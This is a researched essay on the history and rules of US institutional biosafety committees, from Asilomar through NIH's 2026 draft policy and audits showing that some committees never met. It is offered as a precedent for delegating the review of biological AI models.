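# Institutional biosafety committees as a precedent for delegating the review of biological AI models

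## What institutional biosafety committees are and why they were created

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews the safety of biological research at the institution that set it up. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, has required these committees since 1976 as a condition of its grants. A scientist who wants to alter the DNA of a laboratory organism generally needs approval from the committee at the university or company where the work will be done, and for most experiments no federal official reviews the plan. NIH funding is so widespread that virtually every American research university must have a committee, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* (2025), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya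 called the committees the "front lines" of biosafety oversight and promised a new framework around them. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace its original rules.

Developers train biological AI models on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design molecules or organisms. Scientists use these models to search for drugs and vaccines, but the models might also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. People have therefore proposed reviewing the models, and some proposals would delegate the review, meaning that a public authority would hand the decisions to private or institutional reviewers outside it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) delegated the review of genetic engineering in the 1970s to the institutions doing the work, despite objections that people still raise. The fifty years since then may offer lessons for delegating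 the review of biological AI models.

### Recombinant DNA and the terms of laboratory safety

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has joined from different sources. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes the procedure for lay readers. The scientist extracts DNA from two kinds of cell and cuts it with bacterial enzymes. The cut ends fit together, so the pieces rejoin when mixed. One of the pieces, the vector, is usually a virus's DNA or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. The vector carries the foreign piece into a living host cell, which copies the foreign gene along with its own genes as it divides. By 1976 researchers had put genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium of the human gut.

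Biosafety guards against accidents with such material, while biosecurity guards against its theft and deliberate misuse. Undark reports that many scientists suspect an accident at a Soviet laboratory started the 1977 flu pandemic, though others have offered different explanations. It also reports that a federal laboratory employee almost certainly carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. The committees' designers were thinking mainly of accidents. NIH's stated aim in 1976 was to protect laboratory workers, the public and the environment from infection.

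Committees use two four-level scales in most of their discussions. The risk group (RG) ranks a biological agent by the harm it can do to people. Each biosafety level (BSL) is a set of laboratory precautions.

| | Risk group: the agent | Biosafety level: the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not make healthy adults ill, such as the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 | Open benches, lab coats and handwashing, as in a teaching laboratory |
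| 2 | Causes illness that is rarely serious and usually treatable, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, with a ventilated cabinet for steps that make a spray, as in a hospital diagnostic laboratory |
| 3 | Causes serious or fatal illness, for which a treatment or vaccine may exist, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Inward airflow, with all open handling inside cabinets, as in a laboratory that grows tuberculosis cultures |
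| 4 | Causes serious or fatal illness, usually with no treatment or vaccine, such as Marburg virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated zone, as at Texas Biomedical Research Institute |

An agent's risk group and biosafety level (BSL) often have the same number, but somebody has to decide whether they should. HIV belongs to risk group 3, yet hospital laboratories handle patients' blood samples at BSL-2, because the danger depends on both the virus and what a worker does with it. At one New York meeting that Undark observed, committee members debated whether a study with adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in gene therapy, belonged at BSL-1 or BSL-2.

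### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into DNA that could enter *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in 1975 and led the agency through most of the events that followed. Two years after the call, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a convenient way to splice plasmids. Scientists who heard about it at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

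Berg's panel replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). *E. coli* lives in people's intestines and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of them dangerous, so the panel feared that a new piece of DNA might spread through human, animal or plant populations with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: making plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. They also called for an international meeting and asked the director of NIH, which was paying for much of the research, to consider an advisory committee that would write guidelines. They acknowledged that their concerns were based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".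 Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter, so some of the signatories were asking for limits on their own research.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg had chosen the 150 or so scientists who attended, most of them molecular biologists. He and four fellow organisers submitted the conclusions as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). Most work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, but some experiments would have to wait. The organisers set out four grades of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating to air locks and compulsory showers. For riskier work they added weakened bacteria and vectors that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

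The statement has little on who should judge an experiment. It leaves each investigator responsible for deciding whether special circumstances call for more containment, and it contains nothing about local committees. But Emmett Barkley, a safety expert who attended, later recalled that the organisers had wanted a knowledgeable committee at each institution to review containment. He said this at a 2001 conference, which is summarised in NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape*. If he was right, the idea did not reach the published text.

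Outsiders had little part in the meeting. Roger Dworkin, one of four lawyers there, recalls in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) that the sessions were almost entirely technical. By his account, the one policy point that speakers kept repeating was the need to avoid outside control, and the audience was most frightened to hear that they might be liable for injuries. The most vocal scientific critics stayed away and sent an open letter demanding public participation. Dworkin criticised the institution rather than the organisers, who had halted their own work and invited both opponents and the press. He objected that experts in biology had made public policy with almost no help from anyone who knew about policy. The final vote was nearly unanimous, with four or five hands against, and the next day NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as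 interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### Guidelines instead of a law

Fredrickson issued the permanent rules, the NIH Guidelines, on 23 June 1976. They covered NIH's own laboratories and those it funded. They were stricter than the Asilomar terms, according to the abstract of NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, but were not based on a statute. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson stressed that they were guidelines, not regulations, and tended to use "should", although NIH changed some instances to "shall" after a public hearing.

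Fredrickson had two reasons for this choice. He needed rules quickly, because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were losing their hold on scientists and critics in several towns were threatening local bans. He also feared that the formal procedures of a regulatory agency would stop the rules from keeping up with the evidence. But NIH at first included no procedure for revising the Guidelines, and by his own account they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years.

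NIH modelled the committees of 1976 on the boards that already reviewed research on human subjects. Scientists had gradually come to accept those boards, which made the new committees easier to introduce. The committees had modest duties. Each one advised its institution on policy, kept safety reference material and certified that the laboratory had proper containment and trained staff. It did not review the science, and NIH kept the authority to interpret the rules and approve changes to projects.

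### The Cambridge hearing

On the day the Guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a special containment laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had been talking about Frankenstein. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more sober point, quoted in GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026). He argued that people responsible for protecting the public should be trusted least with that job if they say there is no danger at all.

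Councillor David Clem objected that the country was relying on "one agency with a vested interest to initiate, fund, and encourage research", and was assuming that the same agency could regulate without bias and enforce its decisions. This objection to NIH's dual role would have held even if every scientist in the room had been careful and honest.

The Cambridge council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It handed the problem to a board of citizens, which spent months questioning scientists and then recommended that the research go ahead under NIH's rules with a few additions. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed the recommendation into law. The ordinance gave NIH's rules legal force and extended them to privately funded work, which NIH could not regulate. It also essentially barred experiments that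 needed more than the second-highest grade of containment. Phillip Sharp, who co-founded the drug company Biogen, later said that settled rules made the city attractive to the firm.

But public oversight was not always diligent. The city appointed its own Biological Hazards Committee in May 1977, and by September Clem was calling it "inexcusable" that the members had never met, according to Templeton's *Cambridge Councilor Criticizes DNA Monitoring Committee* in the Harvard student newspaper. Few other cities followed Cambridge's example.

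### The defeat of the Kennedy bill

Congress could have addressed Clem's concern nationally. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to all American laboratories, and members of that Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts introduced the administration's bill, then rewrote it radically. His new version would have separated the regulator from the funder by giving an independent commission the power to regulate genetic engineering.

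According to Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan whose account Undark draws on, major scientific organisations rallied against the proposal, and it failed. Wright wrote of the Asilomar approach as a whole that "the goal was self-governance". Fredrickson also records that Congress's enthusiasm cooled through 1977 and 1978 after strong appeals from scientists. The evidence on risk was changing during the same months. Specialists in infection, whom the molecular biologists had largely left out when they wrote the rules, thought it improbable that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become capable of causing an epidemic, and a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 supported their view. Because the lobbying and the reassuring evidence came at the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

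Britain, which Wright compares with the United States in *Molecular Politics*, took a different approach and gave trade union representatives of laboratory workers seats on its national advisory group. In the United States, enforcement still depended mainly on funding. NIH could withhold funding from an institution that broke the rules, but it had no comparable power over a company that received no NIH funding.

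### Why the decisions moved to the institutions

Fredrickson recalled that American researchers "did not want local committees to second-guess their experimental protocols" and felt more comfortable with the expert panels at NIH that already judged their grant applications. They then grew irritated by the delays of central approval, because NIH had to clear every change to an ongoing project in advance. In the revision that took effect in January 1979, NIH exempted many experiments and gave the committees authority to approve certain others. This began to return powers to the research institutions, "where I believe they belong", Fredrickson wrote. The move to local approval seems to have come more from a wish to avoid delays than from a belief in self-government.

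There were better arguments for local review than impatience. The committees had to include, or be able to consult, people who understood both the genetics and the containment. They offered a way to involve the public, and NIH expected them to consider community attitudes. Local reviewers could also see the laboratory. Participants in the 2001 conference heard that a board weighing risks to patients can arguably work from a distance, whereas a biosafety committee needs detailed knowledge of the building, the equipment and the staff's training. This last argument may have become more important over time, since Barkley told the same audience that people in 1976 had considered a central committee acceptable.

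Clem's objection that the funder had an interest in the research also applied to local review, because the committee approving the work belonged to the institution that wanted to do it. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has served on Rutgers University's committee for twenty years, told Undark that the conflict of interest is "inherent" and "built-in".

Scholars still disagree about what the episode proved. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation, more than any rule. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, warns against copying that approach, arguing that scientists narrowed the debate to the risks they knew best. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, read the history of the first Guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves.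 The early record cannot settle this, because the feared hazards turned out to be small, and one would expect years without a disaster whether the committees were good or idle.

In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, saw good theoretical reasons to separate oversight from funding, yet thought that NIH had combined the two reasonably well in the 1970s. He suggested several reasons. Most of the money was federal, so researchers had grants to lose. The advisory committee and its staff worked in public, the director backed the committee while leaving it independent, its membership broadened, and the people involved took the job seriously. Only the first reason concerns the laboratories, and it weakened as industry's spending on health research tripled between 1986 and 1995 and overtook the federal government's.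 The others concern a central body in Bethesda, and Walters notes that by about 1982 what little oversight remained had passed to local institutions.

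## What NIH decides and what it leaves to the committees

NIH writes the rules, decides which experiments they cover and approves a few kinds of experiment itself. It delegates most of the remaining decisions to the committees. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs* (2009) told institutions that the agency's rules place "much of the authority, responsibility, and accountability" for safe research at the local level.

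NIH delegates decisions to institutional biosafety committees. Most experiments that need a committee's approval need no one else's, but the committee applies rules that NIH wrote and can change. If an institution breaks those rules, NIH can take the decision back by requiring federal approval for each of its projects. Delegation differs from self-regulation, in which the people doing the work write their own rules and answer to nobody outside their profession, as scientists did when they put off their own experiments in 1974. It also differs from advice, which leaves the decision to someone else. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, NIH's national panel on genetic engineering, advised the NIH director in this way. Under licensing, an authority judges each application itself, and nobody may lawfully start without its permission.

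### From the grant to the laboratory

The committees' authority starts with NIH's funding terms. *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a section of NIH's grants policy, applies the Guidelines to all research with these molecules at any organisation that receives NIH support for such research, regardless of who funds a particular project. A university with one NIH grant for genetic engineering must therefore send its privately funded genetic engineering to the committee too.

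The current NIH Guidelines (2024) make the institution responsible for ensuring that its research follows the rules. The institution must set up the committee, arrange training for its members and for laboratory staff, and decide whether workers need health monitoring. It chooses the committee's members, subject to NIH's approval, and sends NIH a list of them with short biographies every year.

A committee needs at least five members who together understand the technology and can judge its risks to public health and the environment. At least two must be unaffiliated members, who represent the surrounding community and have no tie to the institution apart from the committee. In its 2009 guidance, NIH suggested local health officials, schoolteachers, estate agents and members of local churches for these seats, and ruled out anyone whose employer does business with the institution. For some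 research, the committee must include a specialist in containing plants or animals. NIH recommends, but does not require, a member from the laboratory's technical staff.

Committee members may not review a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in. If a company follows the Guidelines voluntarily, however, NIH lets members affiliated with the company vote on a project from which they stand to profit, as long as they do not work on it. NIH presumably made this exception because many employees own shares in their company.

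The committee independently assesses the containment an experiment needs, and checks the facilities, the procedures and the training of the people involved. It also reviews continuing research periodically and adopts plans for spills and contaminated workers. It can require more containment than the Guidelines do, but has only limited power to allow less. For example, it may let a laboratory work at BSL-1 instead of BSL-2 when transferring some DNA from a dangerous microbe into a harmless one. Most other reductions need NIH's consent.

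An institution must appoint a biological safety officer if it works at BSL-3 or BSL-4, grows engineered organisms in volumes above ten litres, or studies gene drives, genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. The officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents, advises researchers and reports violations. The officer also sits on the committee, and so may advise a scientist on an application, inspect the laboratory and then vote on the project.

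The lead researcher, whom NIH calls the principal investigator, has the most duties. This person makes the first risk assessment, selects the precautions, trains and supervises the staff, and corrects their mistakes. NIH acknowledges that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process" and that safety depends on the individual doing the work. The lead researcher also makes the first judgement about how much review the experiment needs, despite having the strongest interest in starting it.

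NIH lets the committees decide much of their own procedure. It sets no minimum number of meetings and does not define a quorum, according to NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes*. It recommends that at least one unaffiliated member attend each meeting. Members may discuss applications by email, but NIH expects them to meet, in person or remotely, when they vote.

### The six categories of experiment

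The current Guidelines sort experiments into six categories, Sections III-A to III-F, according to who must approve them and when.

| Section | Who must approve, and when | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director and the committee, before work starts and after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
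| III-B | The NIH biosafety office and the committee, before work starts | Cloning the gene for botulinum or tetanus toxin |
| III-C | The committee for the trial site, before the trial starts, along with any other regulator whose approval the law requires | Gene therapy trials |
| III-D | The committee, before work starts | Engineering an agent from risk groups 2 to 4; growing more than ten litres of engineered culture |
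| III-E | The committee, but the researcher may start on filing a notice | Putting up to two-thirds of a virus's genome into cultured cells; creating genetically modified mice that need only BSL-1 |
| III-F | Nobody | DNA outside any cell, organism or virus; many experiments with *E. coli* K-12 |

NIH itself approves only the experiments in Sections III-A and III-B. The toxins in Section III-B kill half the animals tested at doses below 100 nanograms (a ten-millionth of a gram) per kilogram of body weight. The local committee must also approve these experiments, so it can stop one that NIH has approved.

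The 2009 guidance makes clear that the committee must review and approve research under Section III-E, but may do so after the research has begun. The approval requirement is easy to miss because NIH describes the section as requiring only "notice". If a committee meets every three months, a short experiment could be over before the members discuss it.

Researchers do not have to register exempt experiments. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but a committee may never hear of an experiment that a researcher has wrongly classed as exempt. Some institutions avoid this problem by requiring more than NIH does. The University of Alabama's *Project Registration* rules, for instance, require the committee's approval for all work with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA before it begins.

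### One protocol from application to renewal

Suppose a cell biologist wants to make cultured mouse cells glow so that their movements are visible under a microscope. The biologist plans to use a virus from risk group 2 to carry the gene for a glowing protein into the cells. The virus has lost half its genome, so it cannot multiply in the cells it enters.

The Guidelines treat a virus with less than two-thirds of its genome as defective. If the biologist buys the finished vector and uses it in cells that cannot supply the missing viral genes, the work falls under Section III-E and can start at BSL-1 on the day the biologist files the notice. But many laboratories make their own vectors, which requires a helper system, such as a line of cells that supplies the missing genes. This work falls under Section III-D, usually at BSL-2, and the biologist has to wait for approval. NIH is more cautious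 here because the process might produce a virus that can multiply again.

If the laboratory makes its own vector, the biologist completes and signs a registration document that gives the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequence, the host and vector, the protein the cells will make and the proposed containment. According to the University of Alabama's *Purpose of Project Registration*, an administrator there checks that the application is complete and that the staff have had their training. The biosafety officer then reviews the technical details and inspects the laboratory.

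The committee discusses the application at its next meeting, and much depends on the inserted gene. A gene for a glowing protein raises few concerns, but one that promotes cancer might make the virus more harmful. If the conditions would also let the virus multiply, NIH urges committees to consider raising containment by at least one level. If the members approve, the administrator sends the biologist a letter and work can begin. Under William & Mary's *IBC Meeting & Protocol Update* (2025), the university's committee votes on work in Sections III-A to III-D at a meeting with a quorum. Work in Section III-E can receive conditional approval between meetings and formal committee approval later.

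A year later the biologist may want to use a different virus. The Guidelines require researchers to submit such changes, but institutions differ in how they handle them. The University of Alabama accepts amendments only for minor revisions, and asks for a new submission when a project adds an agent, a procedure or a location. Under UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures*, one designated reviewer can approve a minor amendment, but the full committee considers any significant change that might increase the risk or require stricter containment.

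NIH requires committees to review continuing research periodically, but the parts of the Guidelines on their duties set no expiry date for approvals. The draft NIH Biosafety Policy would limit each approval to three years. After that, the biologist would have to submit a new application, and the committee would review the project from the beginning.

### How NIH gave up decisions

NIH reduced its own role quickly once it began revising the Guidelines. The laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 was the host in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). In 1980 NIH stopped requiring many scientists who used the strain to send the agency details of their experiments, and asked them only to notify their local committee. Later that year it lowered the containment requirements. In July 1981, after representatives of the local committees wrote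 to ask for a change, the advisory committee voted to exempt K-12 research altogether, and most of it remains exempt today.

NIH let local committees decide on much of the E. coli K-12 research, and soon afterwards stopped requiring a decision from anyone outside the laboratory. By then the strain looked far less dangerous than it had in 1974. When NIH extended the Guidelines to synthetic DNA and RNA in 2012, it similarly exempted most research with synthetic molecules that are not designed to replicate, because it concluded that this research raised no significant biosafety concerns.

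Gene therapy took a different course because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had authority over it by statute. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had been reviewing proposals to put engineered genes into patients. In 1995, the committee decided that trials without a new delivery method or target disease could skip its review and go to the FDA alone (NIH, 1996). In July 1996, the NIH director proposed abolishing the committee and leaving all gene therapy approvals to the FDA (NIH, 1997).

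NIH kept the advisory committee but reduced its role. In 2009 researchers still had to wait for the committee's review process to finish before enrolling participants, and the local biosafety committee had to consider the advisory committee's recommendations before giving final approval. In August 2018 NIH proposed streamlining the oversight of gene therapy and focusing the Guidelines more closely on biosafety. The final changes, published in April 2019, ended the advisory committee's review of gene therapy trials. NIH renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to advise on emerging technologies.

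The FDA now judges whether a gene therapy trial is safe enough for patients. The local committee focuses on biosafety, including how staff will administer the product and whether patients might shed the virus. NIH's *FAQs on Externally Administered IBCs* (2015) allow one outside committee to serve every site in a trial, provided that each site registers it and it has two unaffiliated members to represent each local community.

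### The draft policy of August 2026

NIH announced on 9 September 2025 that it would modernise its biosafety rules. According to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, NIH then held six regional listening sessions and considered more than 200 comments. In March 2026 ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, asked NIH to distinguish clearly between what it expects for compliance and what it leaves to local oversight.

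The draft followed on 19 August in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), and comments closed on 19 October. NIH does not appear to have published a final policy by early December 2026. Even if it had, the current Guidelines would apply until at least April 2027, because under the draft the new rules take effect six months after publication.

The draft would extend NIH's rules from genetic engineering to biohazards more generally, and would replace the six categories with three:

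- **NIH and the committee** would both have to approve work with certain new or emerging agents, as well as a first request to use less containment for an agent from risk group 3 or 4.
- **The full committee** would approve most other research on these more dangerous agents, along with most genetic modification and the riskier clinical trials.
- **One member or a subgroup** could approve lower-risk research and minor amendments on the committee's behalf.

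The table shows how some experiments would move.

| Experiment | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a disease-causing microbe a drug resistance that could make the disease harder to control | NIH director and committee | Full committee |
| Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin | NIH biosafety office and committee | Full committee |
| Using less containment for a weakened agent from risk group 3 | NIH | NIH and committee for the first request, then the committee alone for work that NIH has already approved at the lower level |
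| Using a disabled viral vector that carries a harmless marker gene and does not insert itself into the cell's DNA | Committee, before or after work starts | One committee member, before work starts |

The first two rows are based on the absence of both experiments from the draft's list of research that needs NIH's approval. That list may be incomplete, because NIH introduces it with "including". A separate federal policy also prohibits what the government calls dangerous gain-of-function research. But as written, the draft would leave local committees to approve some experiments that now go to NIH.

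In other respects the draft is stricter. It has no equivalent of Section III-E, so all the research it covers would need approval before it starts. It also has no equivalent of the long list of exemptions in Section III-F. The draft includes genetically modified agents from risk group 1, such as engineered *E. coli* K-12, in the research that a single member could approve. Read literally, the draft would bring back review for routine experiments that have been exempt since the early 1980s. Institutions might still exclude some of these experiments, because the draft covers only research with a known or potential risk to human health.

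Single-member review would be the biggest change in how the committees work. The draft would let one member or a subgroup approve some types of research, including work with unmodified agents from risk group 2, well-characterised cell lines and the less dangerous toxins. NIH (2026) states in a table comparing the old and new rules that the Guidelines do not currently permit single-member review. The sections on the committees' duties do not explicitly ban it, so NIH seems to infer a ban from the requirement that the committee approve research and from its own expectation that members meet to vote.

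NIH has good reason to want to remove "red tape for low-risk research", because a committee that spends less time on glowing mouse cells has more time for dangerous viruses. But NIH requires a committee to have several members so that people with different expertise, including at least two from outside the institution, can examine the same plan. A single reviewer cannot provide that range. As safeguards, the draft lets the reviewer refer a project to the full committee, and requires the reviewer to notify the committee of each approval and report it in full at the next meeting. Still, the institution's own safety officer could approve the cell biologist's experiment with glowing mouse cells if the vector did not insert itself into the cells' DNA, and the members from outside the institution might not discuss it until it was under way.

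## Committees that existed but did not review

NIH's list of registered committees shows which institutions have named their members and sent in their biographies. An institution can do both without the committee ever meeting, and even a committee that meets every month will miss experiments that researchers never submit. Minutes can show that a committee met, but checking whether it received every experiment it should have reviewed requires comparing its records with the institution's actual research.

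### What the chairs reported in 1987

The most favourable evidence comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. In 1987 a House committee wanted to know whether biosafety committees could handle proposals to release genetically engineered organisms into the environment. GAO sent a confidential questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH, and 261 (84 percent) replied. Of these, 205 led committees at universities and other public-sector institutions, which had to follow the NIH Guidelines, and 56 led committees at companies, most of which followed the Guidelines voluntarily.

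GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) concluded that the committees had generally complied. All the public-sector committees had at least five members, 93 percent had the two required unaffiliated members, and most kept formal minutes. Company committees did better on several points, including emergency plans for laboratory accidents, which 73 percent had adopted, compared with 41 percent in the public sector. But these companies had registered voluntarily, and GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing such research had registered.

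The chairs were also frank about the gaps.

| Chairs' answers in 1987 | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Covered research was at least "somewhat likely" to go ahead without the committee's prior review | 35% | 26% |
| The full committee had not met to discuss recombinant DNA in the past two years | 25% | 9% |
| The committee never used full meetings to decide on covered proposals | 12% | 2% |
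| The chair alone decided on covered proposals more than half the time | 20% | 8% |

Most of the chairs counted in the top row chose "somewhat likely", the mildest of the three answers that allowed for the possibility. The question was about what could happen at the institution, and a chair cannot count experiments that nobody has mentioned. The answers therefore show that many chairs did not trust their institution's system for finding research, but we cannot estimate from them how much research that system missed.

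A tenth of the public-sector institutions had done no recombinant DNA research in those two years, so some of the committees that held no meetings had nothing to discuss. But at least 15 percent of the institutions had done such research without a full committee meeting about it. Some of them may have had good reason not to meet, because NIH had by then exempted about five-sixths of the research that the Guidelines originally covered.

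GAO also compared what chairs expected with what scientists were planning. According to data from 1984, at least one researcher at each of 25 universities was considering releasing an engineered organism within five years. Three years later, 16 of the 25 chairs said their committee had not reviewed any such proposal and did not expect one in the next two years. Some of the scientists had probably dropped their plans, but it seems unlikely that all had.

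Committees that did receive proposals rarely rejected them. Among their chairs in the public sector, 93 percent said their committee seldom or never denied approval, and 81 percent said it approved most proposals without changes. This may mean that the reviews were weak, or that the proposals were sound and the work was safe. GAO recognised that the laboratories' excellent safety record could not settle the question, because many scientists thought the technique posed little risk anyway.

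### The elm trees at Montana State

While GAO was finishing its survey, newspapers reported that Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, had begun an experiment before asking the university's biosafety committee to review it. He wanted to know whether a genetically engineered strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas syringae* could protect trees from Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told him that he needed its approval. He applied on 15 June 1987, began the experiment on 14 campus elms three days later, and asked the committee for a review on 13 July. It later came out that he had conducted similar experiments in four states, starting as early as 1983.

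The university did not officially set up a biosafety committee until December 1986, although its scientists had been using recombinant DNA for several years. The chair and an administrator told GAO that the administration and some of the researchers had been "lethargic" about it. The committee relied on researchers to report their projects. The chair wrote to every department to ask about relevant projects, but Strobel did not reply. In response to GAO's questionnaire, the chair said he expected no release proposals in the next two years.

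Strobel at first called the experiment an act of "civil disobedience", because he had not wanted the review to disrupt his field-testing schedule. He later said he had acted in haste and had been wrong. He destroyed the trees on 1 September, and the university's president reprimanded him the next day. The EPA told him that any new application would need a co-sponsor and the committee's prior review. These mild sanctions disappointed the committee's chair, who told GAO that if researchers could skip the review whenever the risk was low, each would end up deciding which experiments needed one.

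The case is weaker evidence about NIH's rules than it first appears, because the committee concluded after a hearing that the NIH Guidelines probably did not apply. It did not believe the strain contained recombinant DNA. The EPA's rules on engineered microbial pesticides did apply. But the committee reached its conclusion more than two months after the experiment began, and would have been just as late if the bacteria had contained recombinant DNA.

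### Committees without meetings

The 1987 survey relied on what chairs chose to report. Edward Hammond, who directed the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, tried to check the committees' own records. In January 2004 he faxed almost 400 institutions to ask for the minutes of their last two committee meetings. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, Field's 2005 article in The Chronicle of Higher Education, reports that two-thirds of the public universities and 57 percent of the private ones sent minutes that showed the committee reviewing research. Some of the rest refused to release minutes, and others had none.

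Hammond asked again in 2006 and presented his findings to a House subcommittee in October 2007. *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007) lists many committees that he said did not meet or did not review research.

Utah State University, which advertised its large collection of potential biological weapons agents, could produce minutes of only one biosafety committee meeting. This was the committee's first, an emergency meeting that the university called after Hammond asked for the minutes. The members received a list of projects that the committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years. According to the university, the committee had approved at least 48 projects before it was organised.

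The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for research at a federal poultry laboratory, where scientists had done early experiments to reconstruct major genes of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Hammond asked for the minutes of the committee's review and learned that there had been no review. As far as he could tell, the committee first met in March 2006, a few days after he repeated his request. The members introduced themselves and discussed what such a committee was supposed to do.

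AlphaVax, a North Carolina vaccine company that had received about $42 million in NIH grants since 2002, conceded that its committee had not met since May 2003. Instead, the company emailed safety documents to the members and then filed a memo approving the work. According to a memo sent to a researcher and dated 12 July 2006, the committee had "met and reviewed your amendment" that day, but no meeting had taken place. At North Carolina State University, the outgoing committee chair, a junior faculty member, wrote that he had personally reviewed and approved every project of the past year.

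Much of this evidence comes from the institutions' own letters, memos and minutes, so it does not depend heavily on Hammond's judgement. But he picked the cases, and they do not support his broader claim to Congress that only "a relatively small number" of committees regularly met and reviewed research. His own 2004 survey suggests otherwise, at least for universities, most of which had sent him minutes that showed some review.

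Several institutions replied that they had reviewed research without holding meetings. Hammond reported that the committee at Rockefeller University in New York had met once in 2003, to consider a single project, and before that in 1998. Rockefeller told Field that its committee had reviewed 161 projects between January 2000 and July 2004, and that its electronic record, which included polls of members, was not subject to disclosure. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 projects over a similar period, but its only records were approval letters. Tulane University's committee had worked by telephone and email. Emory University said it had reviewed projects, though not through the full committee or in a formal meeting.

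If these accounts are accurate, the institutions did review research, but committee members seldom or never discussed it together. NIH was partly to blame for the confusion, because the Guidelines did not specify how a committee should meet. Allan Shipp, an official at the NIH biosafety office, told Field that committees still had to meet, because they could not otherwise satisfy the rules on records and open meetings. His office had issued new guidance on minutes in the spring of 2004. After that guidance and requests for their records, the committees at Tulane and Rockefeller began to meet in person, and Emory's full committee began to vote that autumn.

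### Comparing minutes with grants

Hammond also tried to find out whether committees saw the research they were supposed to review. In 2006 he asked every registered committee for three years of minutes. He selected 100 of the institutions that replied, all with laboratories at BSL-3 or above, and left out those that seemed to use such laboratories only for HIV. He noted every project in the minutes that needed BSL-3 precautions. He then searched three databases of federal grants for awards to these institutions for work that appeared to need BSL-3, and checked how many he could match to a review in the minutes.

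| Grants that Hammond could match to a committee review | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| No relevant grants found | 32 |

Hammond told Congress that he could not fully match grants to reviews at 98 percent of the institutions. That figure includes the 32 institutions where he had found no grants to match. Without them it is 97 percent, since he matched every grant at only 2 of the remaining 68. He could match none of the grants at 27 of those 68, or 40 percent.

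But failing to match a grant to a committee's minutes does not prove that the committee never reviewed the project, and much of the evidence for this caution comes from Hammond. In the same set of minutes, 73 percent of the institutions did not routinely name the organisms under discussion, although NIH had told them to. An outsider could hardly connect such minutes to a grant for work on plague or anthrax, even if the committee had examined the project carefully. The Medical College of Georgia told Field that it had left research projects out of its minutes to keep its scientists anonymous.

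Some of the grants may not have needed the committee's review. NIH preferred that committees also review other hazardous biological work but did not require it, and a third of the 100 institutions reviewed only recombinant DNA work. A scientist at one of these could study an unmodified tuberculosis bacterium at BSL-3 without submitting the project to the committee. Hammond also had to judge from database entries which grants needed BSL-3. In addition, a committee might have approved a long-running project before the three years of minutes began.

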